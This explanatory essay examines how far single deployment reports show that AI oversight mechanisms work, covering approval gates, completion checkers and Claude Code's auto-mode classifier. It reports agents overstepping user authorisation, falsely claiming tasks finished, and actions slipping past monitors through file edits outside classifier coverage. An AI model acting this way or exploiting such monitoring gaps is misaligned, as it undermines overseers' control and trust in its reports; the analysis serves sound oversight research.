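# What Single-Deployment Case Studies Can Show About AI Oversight Mechanisms

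## Background: oversight mechanisms, deployment reports and the dispute over single cases

An oversight mechanism is a way for people or other systems to check, block, correct or audit what an AI system does. For example, a bank might require an employee to approve each refund that its chatbot proposes. Much of the evidence on how these mechanisms work in practice comes from accounts of single organisations. Readers have to decide how much such an account shows about that organisation and whether it shows anything about others.

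### Approval, monitoring and audit

Some mechanisms require a person or a second program to approve an action the AI system proposes before the system can take it. OpenAI built such a step into the "agent mode" it announced for ChatGPT in 2025. An agent is an AI system that turns a user's goal into a plan and carries it out using tools such as a web browser, files and other software. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, quote the company's assurance that ChatGPT "requests permission before taking actions of consequence".

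Other mechanisms let the system act and rely on monitoring and later review. Software keeps a log, and people read it or respond to alerts. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, the scientists run their agents on set tasks and then go through the outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously. Some results that looked finished turned out to rest on a shortcut or on misaligned data.

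The third arrangement is external audit, in which people who neither built nor run the system examine its records or test it themselves. Manheim and Homewood (2025) write in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that firms have incentives to hide their failures, or at least not to look very hard for them, which is a reason to use outsiders.

One deployment often has several oversight mechanisms running at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of oversight with examples from medicine. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. If few patients come to harm in such a hospital, the reason might be any of these three mechanisms or something else.

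Manheim and Homewood use "oversight" more narrowly. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during the system's operation and aim to prevent failures. "Oversight" takes place after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives. By these definitions, the approval step is control and the review of logs is oversight. They call the two together "supervision", which is close to the broad sense of "oversight mechanism" defined above. They concede that the boundary between control and oversight can shift. If a factory has a human inspector at the end of an automated production line, its managers decide whether to describe it as a machine under oversight or as a single system with a human inside it.

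For a reader, the kind of evidence each arrangement produces matters more than its label. Successful control prevents failures, so nobody can count them directly. After-the-fact oversight succeeds by finding failures, which can be counted, but the count leaves out any that nobody found.

### Deployment reports

A deployment report describes how an oversight mechanism worked in real use in one organisation, product or jurisdiction. Its writer may be the company that built the system, the business or public agency that uses it, or an outsider whom the organisation let in, as the laboratory did with Passi and Singh. Reports range from blog posts to long formal evaluations. A company describing its own safeguard often has customers and regulators among its readers, so it usually has more to lose from publishing bad news than an outsider does.

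So much of the evidence comes in this form partly because the mechanisms are new. Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective human oversight "are yet to be understood", and Passi and Singh date the move of autonomous agents into daily use to 2026, so there has been little time for many comparable deployments to accumulate.

Access is another constraint. The log of an agent's work may hold customers' data and trade secrets, so a researcher who wants to compare ten companies needs permission from each, while a company's own staff can study its log without seeking permission. Passi and Singh advise organisations that deploy agents to insist on access to incident records and on independent review, which suggests that such access is not standard.

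Trials can also be too slow. Gaube and colleagues point to shorter cycles between development and deployment, and to models whose performance drifts over time. A careful trial that takes a year may end after the company has already replaced the system being tested. All this explains why readers have to work with single reports, but it doesn't make those reports more convincing.

### Cause and validity

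Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A reduction is measured against a baseline, and the natural baseline is the same deployment without the mechanism. On this counterfactual view of causation, a mechanism's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

Suppose a software company lets an agent change its code only after an engineer approves each change. In one month the engineers reject 40 changes, 25 of which would have broken something. Automated tests later in the process would have caught 15 of those 25, so the approval step prevented 10 failures. That figure is right only if everything else would have stayed the same. Without the approval step, the company might have given the agent fewer permissions, or the engineers might have written more tests. The company can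 count the rejections in its log, but it has to estimate the number of failures prevented, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise.

The doubts that follow fall under two standard terms, internal and external validity, which come from *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), a survey written for people who study teaching. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the instance studied. External validity concerns which other people, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. In the example, the figure of 10 is a matter of internal validity, while whether a bank with different engineers and a different agent would also prevent failures is a matter of external validity.

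Campbell and Stanley consider internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, and they warn that features that strengthen internal validity may weaken external validity, and vice versa. The software company could test its approval step rigorously by randomly choosing which changes to a small practice project need approval, but the result might not hold for its real projects.

A finding can also be correct for the deployment it came from but fail elsewhere because one condition has changed. Manheim and Homewood mention a self-driving car whose oversight assumes that someone on board can take over in heavy rain or after a sensor fault. This oversight fails when the car carries only children, even if every record of its trips with adults is accurate.

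Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) argue that validity belongs to inferences, not to designs or methods. Readers therefore cannot judge whether a deployment report is valid until someone states the conclusion to be drawn from it. For example, the same log may be excellent evidence that engineers rejected 40 changes but poor evidence that the rejections did any good.

### The dispute over single cases

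Social scientists have argued for decades over how much one case can show. Early in that debate, Campbell and Stanley judged the one-shot case study, in which a researcher observes a group once after it receives some treatment, to be "of almost no scientific value". They argue that evidence requires a comparison, and that this design compares a carefully studied group with only a general impression of what would have happened otherwise. Adding detail about the group does not fix the problem, and they call the attempt the error of misplaced precision. They suggest that researchers halve the description and use the saved effort to study a second group.

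Many deployment reports may describe only the months after a company installs a monitor, leaving readers to guess what would have happened without it. A measurement taken beforehand would not settle whether the monitor caused a change, because other events could have caused it. Campbell and Stanley describe a 1940 classroom study in which students' attitudes shifted after they read Nazi propaganda. France fell during the study, and that news seemed a more likely cause of the shift than the reading.

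Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that Campbell later changed his mind. By 1975 he was writing of his own "earlier dogmatic disparagement of case studies". He reasoned that a theory which explains one feature of a case also has implications for dozens of others, and a conscientious researcher keeps the theory only if most of those implications turn out to be true. He had also observed that researchers who know a case well often find no explanation that satisfies them, whereas they would find too many if single cases did not constrain theories.

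The same argument applies to the software company. If attentive engineers keep its failure rate low, then their rejections should come with specific reasons, unhurried reviews should catch more than rushed ones, and failures should cluster among the changes that bypass approval. Any of these predictions could prove false. But Campbell changed his mind about case studies by an alert investigator with thorough local knowledge. A reader can't check any of these predictions from a short announcement with a single success rate, so the 1963 verdict still seems about right for it.

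In 1994 the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba reached a similar conclusion using statistical reasoning. They argued that a single observation cannot test a causal explanation, since a rival cause, measurement error or chance could have produced it. They advised finding more observations, which could come from within the same case. One deployment is one case, but the company can break its record down by team, week and type of change to make comparisons that the overall total hides.

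In *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, a chapter of their 2005 book, George and Bennett argue that older single-case studies in political science were often instructive but their findings did not accumulate. Each study followed its author's interests and whatever data were easily available. George and Bennett recommend asking the same general questions of every case, even when only one has been studied so far. They also defend the use of single cases that pose "tough tests" for a theory. Findings about AI oversight can fail to accumulate for similar reasons. If one company publishes the number of actions it blocked and another publishes its average review time, readers cannot compare the two results.

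In *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology*, Brady, Collier and Seawright (2006) gave the fullest defence of evidence from inside a case. They distinguish two kinds of observation. A data-set observation is a row in a table, with all the scores for one case. A causal-process observation is a piece of information about context, process or mechanism. Process tracing tests rival explanations of one outcome against evidence from within the case, and it relies largely on causal-process observations.

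Their best example is childbed fever in the Vienna General Hospital. From 1839 to 1847, mothers in the first maternity clinic, which trained medical students, died at more than two and a half times the rate of mothers in the second, which trained midwives. The rates had been nearly the same in the years when both groups worked in both clinics. Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in the first clinic, found the clue he needed when a student's knife pricked a colleague during an autopsy and the colleague died of what looked like the same disease. Students, unlike midwives, went from autopsies to examining mothers. In May 1847 Semmelweis made doctors and students disinfect their hands, and the death rate there fell to that of the second clinic.

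The political scientist Nathaniel Beck had objected that "causal-process observation" might be an oxymoron. He argued that such clues may help to explain a single event but do not support general explanations, which he took to be the aim of social science. Brady and colleagues reply with cases like Semmelweis's, where a clue led to general knowledge. The reply is fair, though much of the evidence in that case came from the death rates before and after the new rule. Beck's concession about single events is already useful to someone reading a deployment report, since whether a mechanism prevented harm in one company is a question about particular events. Shively, another participant in the exchange, gave the harder warning that an explanation may be correct for an unusual case and still not apply to others.

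Flyvbjerg, who spent years studying city planning in the Danish city of Aalborg, answers five common objections to case studies. Critics say that general theory is worth more than knowledge of particulars, but he replies that the study of human affairs has produced no predictive theory. He also argues that case studies can test hypotheses, whereas critics say they are good only for suggesting them. He grants that case studies are often hard to summarise, but blames the complexity of what they describe and thinks that good ones deserve to be read whole.

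His two remaining answers bear most directly on deployment reports. To the objection that nobody can generalise from one case, he says that it depends on the case and how the researcher chose it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. One well-documented failure of an approval step would refute a claim that such steps never fail, though one success would not prove a general rule. The researcher's choice of which case to study, known as case selection, is therefore part of the evidence.

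The last objection is that case studies tend to confirm what the researcher already believed. Flyvbjerg thinks the opposite, and cites researchers who say that close contact with a case forced them to give up their preconceptions. He himself went to Aalborg expecting free markets to work as textbooks describe, and found business leaders making deals with politicians to block competition. But his evidence is mostly testimony from independent scholars, who could publish whatever they found. It is doubtful that a company writing about its own monitor would give up its preconceptions in the same way, given the incentives that Manheim and Homewood describe.

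### Four kinds of claim

Many of these disagreements shrink once each party says which conclusion it has in mind. Campbell and Stanley were attacking causal conclusions; a one-shot study can still establish that something took place. Four kinds of claim turn up in deployment reports, and the software company could make all of them from one month's work:

- **It is possible.** Engineers can review every change that an agent proposes while the company goes on shipping software. One genuine instance is enough to establish this.
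- **It happened.** The engineers rejected 40 changes that month. The claim stands or falls with the records and with what the company counted as a rejection.
- **It was caused here.** The approval step prevented 10 failures. This is a claim about a counterfactual, and it needs internal validity.
- **It holds elsewhere.** A bank that adopts the same step will prevent failures too. This needs external validity, and with it some theory of generalisation: an account of why the result should survive the move to other engineers, another agent and other work.

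## Sorting the claims a report makes

Deployment reports seldom separate these four kinds of claim, and one sentence can contain several. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes AgentRunner, a system in which AI agents do tasks such as changing schedules for businesses with many branches, and a second agent reviews the riskier steps. One sentence in the abstract reports that the system is in real use, completes 88.9% of tasks, has a 0.5% rate of unreviewed high-risk operations, is as safe as a version that applies every check to every task, and cuts delay by 46.8% and cost by 58.2%.

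A reader can sort such a sentence by splitting it into pieces with one verb each and asking what would make each piece false. The 88.9% is a claim that something happened, since it would be false if a recount of the 537 tasks Pan and Hou collected over four weeks gave a different number. The cost saving is a claim about cause, since it would be false if the same tasks would have cost no more under full checking. Pan and Hou later call ungoverned execution "categorically unacceptable in enterprise contexts". That covers businesses they never studied, so it is a claim that the result holds elsewhere.

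Rewriting each piece in the past tense with a place and a date also helps. "The system completes 88.9% of tasks" becomes "the system completed 88.9% of 537 tasks on one software platform in four weeks". If the new version seems to have lost something, the original implied a cause or a result that extends to other deployments. Words such as "reduces", "prevents" and "ensures" are causal claims, and "safer" or "faster" implies a comparison that the writer may not have made. "Can" needs the most care. "Reviewers can catch harmful actions" is true if one reviewer once caught one, but a manager choosing a product will probably take it to mean that reviewers usually do.

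### What one case settles by logic

A single success can prove that something is possible, even if later attempts elsewhere fail, but a single failure doesn't prove that it is impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with unicorns, since failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. Likewise, a company that tried an approval step and gave it up has not proved that the step is unworkable.

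A single case can refute a universal claim, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. One harmful action that a reviewer looked at and missed refutes the claim that reviewers always notice. Flyvbjerg illustrates this with Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who held that heavier objects fall faster. Two equal weights dropped together fall side by side. Stuck together, they make one object twice as heavy, which by Aristotle's rule should fall faster than either did alone. Galileo concluded that weight makes no difference to the acceleration, so a single experiment, perhaps only an imagined one, overturned a view that had lasted nearly two thousand years. But Aristotle's rule allowed no exceptions, and few claims about human reviewers are that strict.

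One case can also refute a claim that a condition is strictly necessary or strictly sufficient for an outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. People often cite a case that refutes one of these claims as evidence against the other. The political scientist Douglas Dion discusses an example in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998). Richard Lebow had studied thirteen international crises in which one state failed to deter another. In eight of them, all four conditions that are necessary for success under deterrence theory were present, and Lebow counted this against the theory. Dion answers that these eight crises show only that the conditions are not sufficient. In the other five, at least one condition was missing and deterrence failed, as the theory predicts.

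Readers of AI incident reports can easily make the same mistake. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records after an employee has approved the deletion. This refutes the claim that an approval step is enough to prevent such losses, but it isn't evidence against the claim that an approval step is necessary to run such an agent safely. Only a deployment that ran safely without one would refute that second claim.

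A refutation is also only as reliable as the observation behind it. A research note on Flyvbjerg's article, *Case studies and popperian falsification*, points out that Popper considered all research findings fallible, which must include counterexamples. Dion's discussion of revolutions shows how much a refutation can depend on a definition. In one simplified theory, a social revolution requires a crisis of the state. Barbara Geddes tested this on Latin America, using military defeat or loss of territory in the previous twenty years as the sign of a crisis, and found two revolutions without one, Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979. She granted that another measure of external threat could reclassify both, in which case they would no longer be counterexamples. Similarly, whether a reviewer "missed" a harmful action depends on whether the action appeared on the reviewer's screen, and on whether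 raising a doubt without stopping the action counts as noticing it.

### Why claims about rates escape

Most claims about oversight describe rates or tendencies, which one case cannot refute. If reviewers catch 95% of harmful actions, they miss one in twenty, so a single miss is consistent with the claim. Three independent misses in a row would have a probability of about one in 8,000, which would be strong evidence against the claim but still wouldn't contradict it. One deployment also cannot establish the rate at another, because the two groups of reviewers may not be equally attentive.

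Evidence for or against such claims comes in degrees, and Dion works out how much a few cases can add. He uses Bayes' rule, which says how far a new observation should shift a belief. Take the claim that serious agent failures happen only where human review has lapsed. Suppose a reader gives it an even chance of being true. The rival view is that lapses have nothing to do with failures but are present half the time anyway. The reader now examines one failure and finds a lapse. The claim made that certain and the rival gave it a probability of one half, so the new probability of the claim is

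(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67.

It reaches 94% after four such failures in a row and exceeds 95% after five. A single failure without a lapse would reduce it to zero.

These figures depend heavily on the rival hypothesis, so they may be less encouraging for small studies than they look. If the rival is that lapses are present 90% of the time, the reader needs nearly 30 failures in a row with a lapse to reach 95%. This rival is harder to rule out and also more plausible here, because investigators who look for a lapse after an accident can usually find one. Dion similarly says of revolutions that the hardest critic to answer is one who thinks anybody could find a state crisis anywhere. He adds that some conditions are necessary but trivial, as oxygen is for presidential elections, and that others, such as graduation ceremonies, come before every election without being necessary.

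Dion also considers conditions that are only nearly always present. If the condition holds in 95% of cases and the rival hypothesis is that it holds in 90%, the reader needs more than 50 cases to tell the two apart. Yet he recommends that researchers work where they can with the strict version, in which the condition is always present, because they then have to explain any exception. His example is the historian Robert Fogel, who asked why economic arguments against slavery gained support in the United States in the prosperous years from 1843 to 1857. Someone who thinks that such arguments usually need a recession can dismiss the period as an accident, but Fogel looked further and found a hidden depression among northern workers.

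This advice suits software better than people. If a program is supposed to block every unapproved payment and one gets through, either the program has a fault or there is a way around it, and its owners should find out which. But tiredness may be enough to explain why a tired reviewer misses one action in a hundred.

### A gate on finished work

Nguyen and Tran (2026) did much of this sorting themselves in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*. In their system, several AI agents work on shared tasks. Because an agent may report a task finished when it isn't, a separate checker makes that decision. The agent submits a claim with its evidence, and the checker tests eleven conditions, including whether the evidence is strong enough and whether someone is clearly responsible for the task. If all eleven hold, the checker records a "success" and the system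 accepts the task as complete. In any doubtful case it withholds acceptance, which engineers call failing closed. The checker can read the work but not change it. If it could repair a faulty result before accepting it, the log wouldn't show which results were sound when submitted.

The log contains 1,801 finished checks, one of them with no recorded outcome. Of the remaining 1,800, the checker passed 1,791, or 99.5%. It blocked eight, and one failed.

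Nguyen and Tran warn against reading that figure as the share of tasks the agents did properly. It is the share of checks in which the checker accepted the agent's claim, so a checker that accepted everything would score 100%. If the checker blocks a claim and then accepts it after the agent repairs the work, the log shows one success in two checks, although the task was completed. The figure also excludes tasks that never reached the checker.

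The figure also reflects very little actual use. Nguyen and Tran class only 17 of the checks as production events, and the checker passed nine of these (53%) and blocked eight. The other 1,784 came from tests, drills and similar activity, and all but two were successes, so the 99.5% is almost entirely a result about tests. Of the 1,801 rows, 1,762 (97.83%) came from a single burst of reporting, which makes them closer to one snapshot than to a record of the gate working over months.

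A result of 53% is not necessarily worse than one of 99.5%. A gate that blocks half of all claims may be stopping agents from claiming success too early, or it may be delaying good work. The same generic reason is recorded in the log for all eight blocks, so nobody can tell which. Any one of those blocks is enough to prove that the gate can withhold acceptance in real use.

The design also includes the universal claim that every claim of completion passes through the gate. Nguyen and Tran found 69 production tasks, of which 11 had at least one check. All four tasks recorded as complete had been through a check. This is only weak support for the universal claim, though a single completed task without a check would have refuted it. The gate's coverage is not 11 in 69, because some of the 69 tasks may never have been ready for completion.

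A second, advisory checker ran alongside the gate in "shadow" mode, in which the system records the checker's verdicts but doesn't act on them. It agreed with the final outcome in 98.58% of the 1,548 comparable cases and never passed as safe a case that should have been blocked, though there seem to have been only two such cases. Only two of its 518 warnings matched a case that was really blocked, a precision of 0.39%. Anyone who acted on its warnings would have stopped work more than 250 times for each correct stop, and Nguyen and Tran kept it advisory.

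Near the start of the paper they set out a table of claims made and not made, which comes to this in plainer words:

| Subject | What Nguyen and Tran report | What they do not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of finished work | The share of recorded checks that passed | That tasks succeeded from start to finish |
| Structure of the system | That event types, settings and consistency scans agree | That every underlying decision was correct |
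| Advisory checker | Its opinions in shadow mode | That it has authority to admit work |
| Recovery from errors | A design and a route for recovery | That recovery works |
| Other settings | One operator, plus a note on a second project | That the results hold across projects or in production generally |

Most deployment reports would benefit from a table like this. It separates the events recorded in the log from the claims about cause and about other settings that a hurried reader might add. In the second project, for example, the same procedure ran on four tasks in another codebase, which shows that somebody can use it there but not that it improves the work.

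Even so, the table doesn't cover one claim. Nguyen and Tran write in their conclusion that the gate and its records make completion decisions "easier to withhold when evidence is weak". This implies a comparison, most naturally with the same system without the gate, which they say they never ran.

### From a working design to a guarantee

Pan and Hou's wording is much bolder. In AgentRunner, every action on an outside system must go through one component, the ToolGateway. It checks the user's permissions and which branches the action affects, and it holds risky actions until a person confirms them. Pan and Hou write that bypassing the ToolGateway is "architecturally impossible", and that their deployment turned AI governance into a "system architecture guarantee".

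A guarantee covers every future request, including those nobody has thought of yet. Pan and Hou have a sensible design and four weeks of good behaviour in use, which can't establish a guarantee. A mathematical proof about the gateway's code might, under stated assumptions, but they list formal verification as future work.

The paper's results refute the claim that no high-risk operation goes ahead without review, which is probably what most customers would take "guarantee" to mean. AgentRunner's rate of unreviewed high-risk operations was 0.5% overall and 1.2% among tasks on the lightest level of checking. These operations may still have gone through the gateway, so the results don't refute the claim that nothing can bypass it.

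The paper contains a likely explanation. Tasks on the lightest level skip the reviewing agent, and an AI model helps decide which level a task belongs on. Pan and Hou estimate that about 3.4% of tasks start on the wrong level. They say the guarantees hold whichever model a company uses, which may be true of the gateway's fixed rules but can't be true of a decision a model makes. The text also describes sending high-risk repairs back to the reviewing agent, but in the published algorithm a repaired plan goes straight to the gateway.

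Careful wording makes a report easier to judge but adds no evidence, so none of this makes AgentRunner's evidence worse than Nguyen and Tran's. In one respect it is better, because Pan and Hou compare several versions of their system. The rate of unreviewed high-risk operations was 6.3% without the reviewing agent and 12.8% with a single ungoverned agent. Pan and Hou don't explain how they ran the ungoverned agent on real companies' tasks, which matters a good deal for a causal claim, but Nguyen and Tran have no such comparison.

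### Existence, use and effect

Many overstatements come from failing to distinguish whether an oversight mechanism exists, whether it was used, and whether it had an effect. A specification or the code can show that it exists. Showing that it was used requires records from real operation, and showing that it had an effect requires some comparison with what would have happened without it. For example, a software company may require engineers to approve every change but let urgent changes skip approval. Or its engineers may approve every change without reading any of them, in which case the log will contain an approval for every change even though the rule may have no effect.

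Nguyen and Tran's system includes a way to roll back to a safe state after an error, but the records contain no real rollback. The gate on finished work was used in production, but its effect is unknown.

*RESEARCHLOOP* (Xia and Wang, 2026) builds a similar separation into software for managing AI-assisted research. A ledger lists each statement intended for a paper, its type and the evidence it needs. A statement about design needs a specification, one about process needs reports or logs of what was done, and one about effectiveness needs controlled runs against a fixed baseline. The paper distinguishes, for example, the claim that the software records hashes (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed) from the claim that recording hashes makes research more reproducible.

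When Xia and Wang applied the ledger to their own work, they admitted the claim that their software reduces unsupported statements in AI-written reports. The rate of such statements was 8.43 percentage points lower than with an ordinary prompt, but a test across the 16 tasks gave a p-value of about 0.08. If the software made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. An earlier experiment with 225 runs had found no effect from one of the main components, and the ledger lists the claim that this component has an effect as blocked. Xia and Wang deserve credit for leaving that claim visible. However, their sample rule for admitting the effectiveness claim only tests whether the required files exist. Files that recorded a null result would also pass, so a reader still has to check what they contain.

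Even a record that a mechanism was used may not show that the action was carried out. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate that checks, just before an agent acts, whether the action still matches an earlier approval, and then writes a receipt. Wang points out that a receipt can survive a crash even though the action never reached the outside system, so it proves only that the gate released the action. In a test with 4,800 file uploads, Wang therefore retrieved the stored files separately and confirmed that they matched what had been approved.

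That confirms what the actions did, but it doesn't show how the gate affected its users. The design is meant to save time by preparing approvals in advance. At the highest load in the test, the final check took at most about 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases, compared with 334 when the system sought approval at the last moment. But the whole job became slower, with the average time, including the preparation and the wait, rising from 484 milliseconds to 2,013.

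## Checking the counts

An accurate figure in a deployment report can still mislead. Readers can ask what total the figure is based on, how people found the cases it counts, and how often the mechanism missed a case it should have caught. Nguyen and Tran's pass rate, for instance, falls from 99.5% to 53% when the total includes only production events.

The answers often depend on two quantities. Coverage is the share of the AI system's activity that the mechanism sees. The catch rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions within that activity that the mechanism stops or flags. If a bank employee reviews half of a chatbot's refunds and catches 80% of the bad ones among them, she catches 40% of all bad refunds, provided that bad refunds are equally common in the half she doesn't review.

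### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the user to approve these actions one at a time. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a mode in which an AI classifier makes this decision instead. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so its error rates now matter to many people.

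Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately allows tools that only read or search, and any actions covered by narrow permissions the user has already granted. It also lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder. The classifier judges the remaining actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier works in two stages. An AI model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, reasoning step by step, and may allow it. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. It also withholds web pages and other tool output, since an attacker could hide instructions there. After a block, the agent can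 try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Origin of the actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Ordinary use by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Real sessions in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
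| 1,000 synthetic cases | Generated attempts to send private data elsewhere | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first one flagged, so it reduces mistaken blocks at the price of more misses.

The 0.4% amounts to about 40 mistaken blocks in 10,000 calls. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those calls include the reads and edits that skip the classifier. If only 4,000 of them reached it, the rate among the actions it judged would be 1%. Most blocks could still be mistakes even when the rate of mistaken blocks is low. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The classifier would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

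### Nine misses out of 52

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions is about nine misses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the true miss rate. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The catch rate on such actions could therefore be between 70% and 91%. The 57 misses among the 1,000 synthetic cases give a much narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but Anthropic wrote those cases itself. Anthropic explains that the set of 52 is small because each entry requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it.

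The first-stage figure of 6.6% cannot be a simple count out of 52, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, which would smooth out variation in the classifier's answers but wouldn't add actions to the sample.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and a bigger problem may be how Anthropic found the 52 actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody flagged.

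This could bias the result in either direction. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's recorded history. A busy employee could easily make the same mistake and not notice the problem, in which case the sample leaves out some of the actions that are hardest for the classifier. But other unnoticed actions may have been blatant ones that a tired employee approved without reading, and the classifier might have caught those easily.

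Anthropic also used the 52 actions for tuning. It adjusted the first stage to miss fewer of them, and it compared versions of the classifier's input partly by their results on this set. Classifiers usually perform better on examples that guided their design than on new ones, so the tuning makes the 17% miss rate more likely to be too low than too high. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", and it is higher than the 5.7% on synthetic cases.

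Details like these are easily lost when other people repeat a figure. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the 17% as a rate "on production traffic". That description fits the 10,000 ordinary calls, but the 17% came from 52 actions that Anthropic picked because they were dangerous.

### Coverage of the dangerous actions

Ji and colleagues' own test of auto mode shows how coverage and catch rate combine. They gave the agent 128 requests for routine chores, such as cancelling old jobs on a computing cluster or deleting outdated files, and in many of them left it unclear which items the user meant. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode stopped 27 of them (19%).

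The classifier blocked 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 19%. Another 51 never reached it because they were edits to files in the project folder, which made up 93 of the agent's 253 changes. The remaining 91 unauthorised actions, including the 27 that were blocked, did reach the classifier. Coverage was 64% and the catch rate was 30%, which multiply to give the 19%.

Coverage of all actions can be a poor guide to coverage of the dangerous ones. In the job-cancelling tasks, only 47 of 89 actions (53%) reached the classifier, but 30 of the 32 unauthorised ones did (94%). In the file-deleting tasks, only 35 of 84 unauthorised actions (42%) reached it. The agent often couldn't find the command it expected, so it edited the file that listed the stored items instead. If a company reports that its monitor covers 95% of activity, but an agent can do the most damage in the other 5%, the company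 has left out the more useful figure, which is coverage of the dangerous actions.

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because people can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Ji and colleagues answer that such review is less reassuring when the folder contains files that control a live system. Both points seem right, and how much the gap matters depends on what a company keeps in its project folders. The missing commands were a feature of the test environment, so dangerous edits may be rarer in ordinary work.

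Ji and colleagues deliberately made authorised and unauthorised targets similar in this test, so the classifier's 70% miss rate does not correct Anthropic's 17%, and they warn against comparing the two directly. Auto mode now has estimated catch rates of 83% and 30%, for different kinds of dangerous action. A catch rate depends on both the mechanism and the cases it is tested on, so readers can't interpret one without a description of the cases.

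### Why approval rates say little

When people review an agent's actions, a company may have no catch rate to report and may instead report the share of actions they approved. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and it cites the figure in arguing that manual approval is a weak safeguard. The figure alone doesn't support that conclusion, or the conclusion that the agent rarely proposes anything bad, which a company selling an approval step could draw from the same number.

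Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *f* the share of harmless requests that reviewers refuse, and *s* the reviewers' catch rate. Reviewers approve the harmless requests that they don't mistakenly refuse, plus the dangerous requests that they miss:

approval rate = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *s*)

This formula multiplies the catch rate by *d*, which is usually tiny. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, replacing reviewers who catch nothing with reviewers who catch everything lowers the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

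At that rate of dangerous requests, a 93% approval rate is equally consistent with reviewers who catch nothing and refuse 7.01% of harmless requests and with reviewers who catch everything and refuse 6.91% of harmless requests. Nobody knows how often users refuse harmless requests accurately enough to tell these apart. Users do so for many reasons, including changing their minds about what they want.

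An approval rate is more informative when dangerous requests are common. If 20% of requests are dangerous and reviewers refuse 7% of all requests, they catch at most 35% of the dangerous ones. Such a limit might help in judging a fraud team that reviews only payments a program has already marked as suspicious. It is too loose to be useful for an agent doing routine coding, where dangerous requests are rare.

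A rise in the approval rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have become careless, or a newer model may be making fewer requests that they dislike.

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly. The company places cases it knows are bad among ordinary ones and records how many the reviewer catches, so it doesn't have to estimate *d* or *f*. The result still depends on whether the planted cases resemble real ones and whether reviewers behave normally if they suspect a test.

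### When a monitor finds no incidents

Surgeons faced a version of this problem when keyhole surgery became popular and some of them reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand had set out in 1983. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper end of the 95% interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the example of 167 patients with no reactions to a treatment, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.8%.

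The surgeons could at least assume that they would notice a death. A monitor may miss an incident, so the rule needs the catch rate as well. Suppose that each session with an AI agent has probability *p* of containing an incident, and that the monitor detects an incident with probability *s*. The chance that it detects one in any given session is *p* × *s*, and the chance that it detects none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

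(1 − *ps*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *ps*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *ps*, ln(1 − *ps*) is very close to −*ps*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *s*)

If incidents were more frequent than this, the monitor would have detected at least one of them more than 95% of the time.

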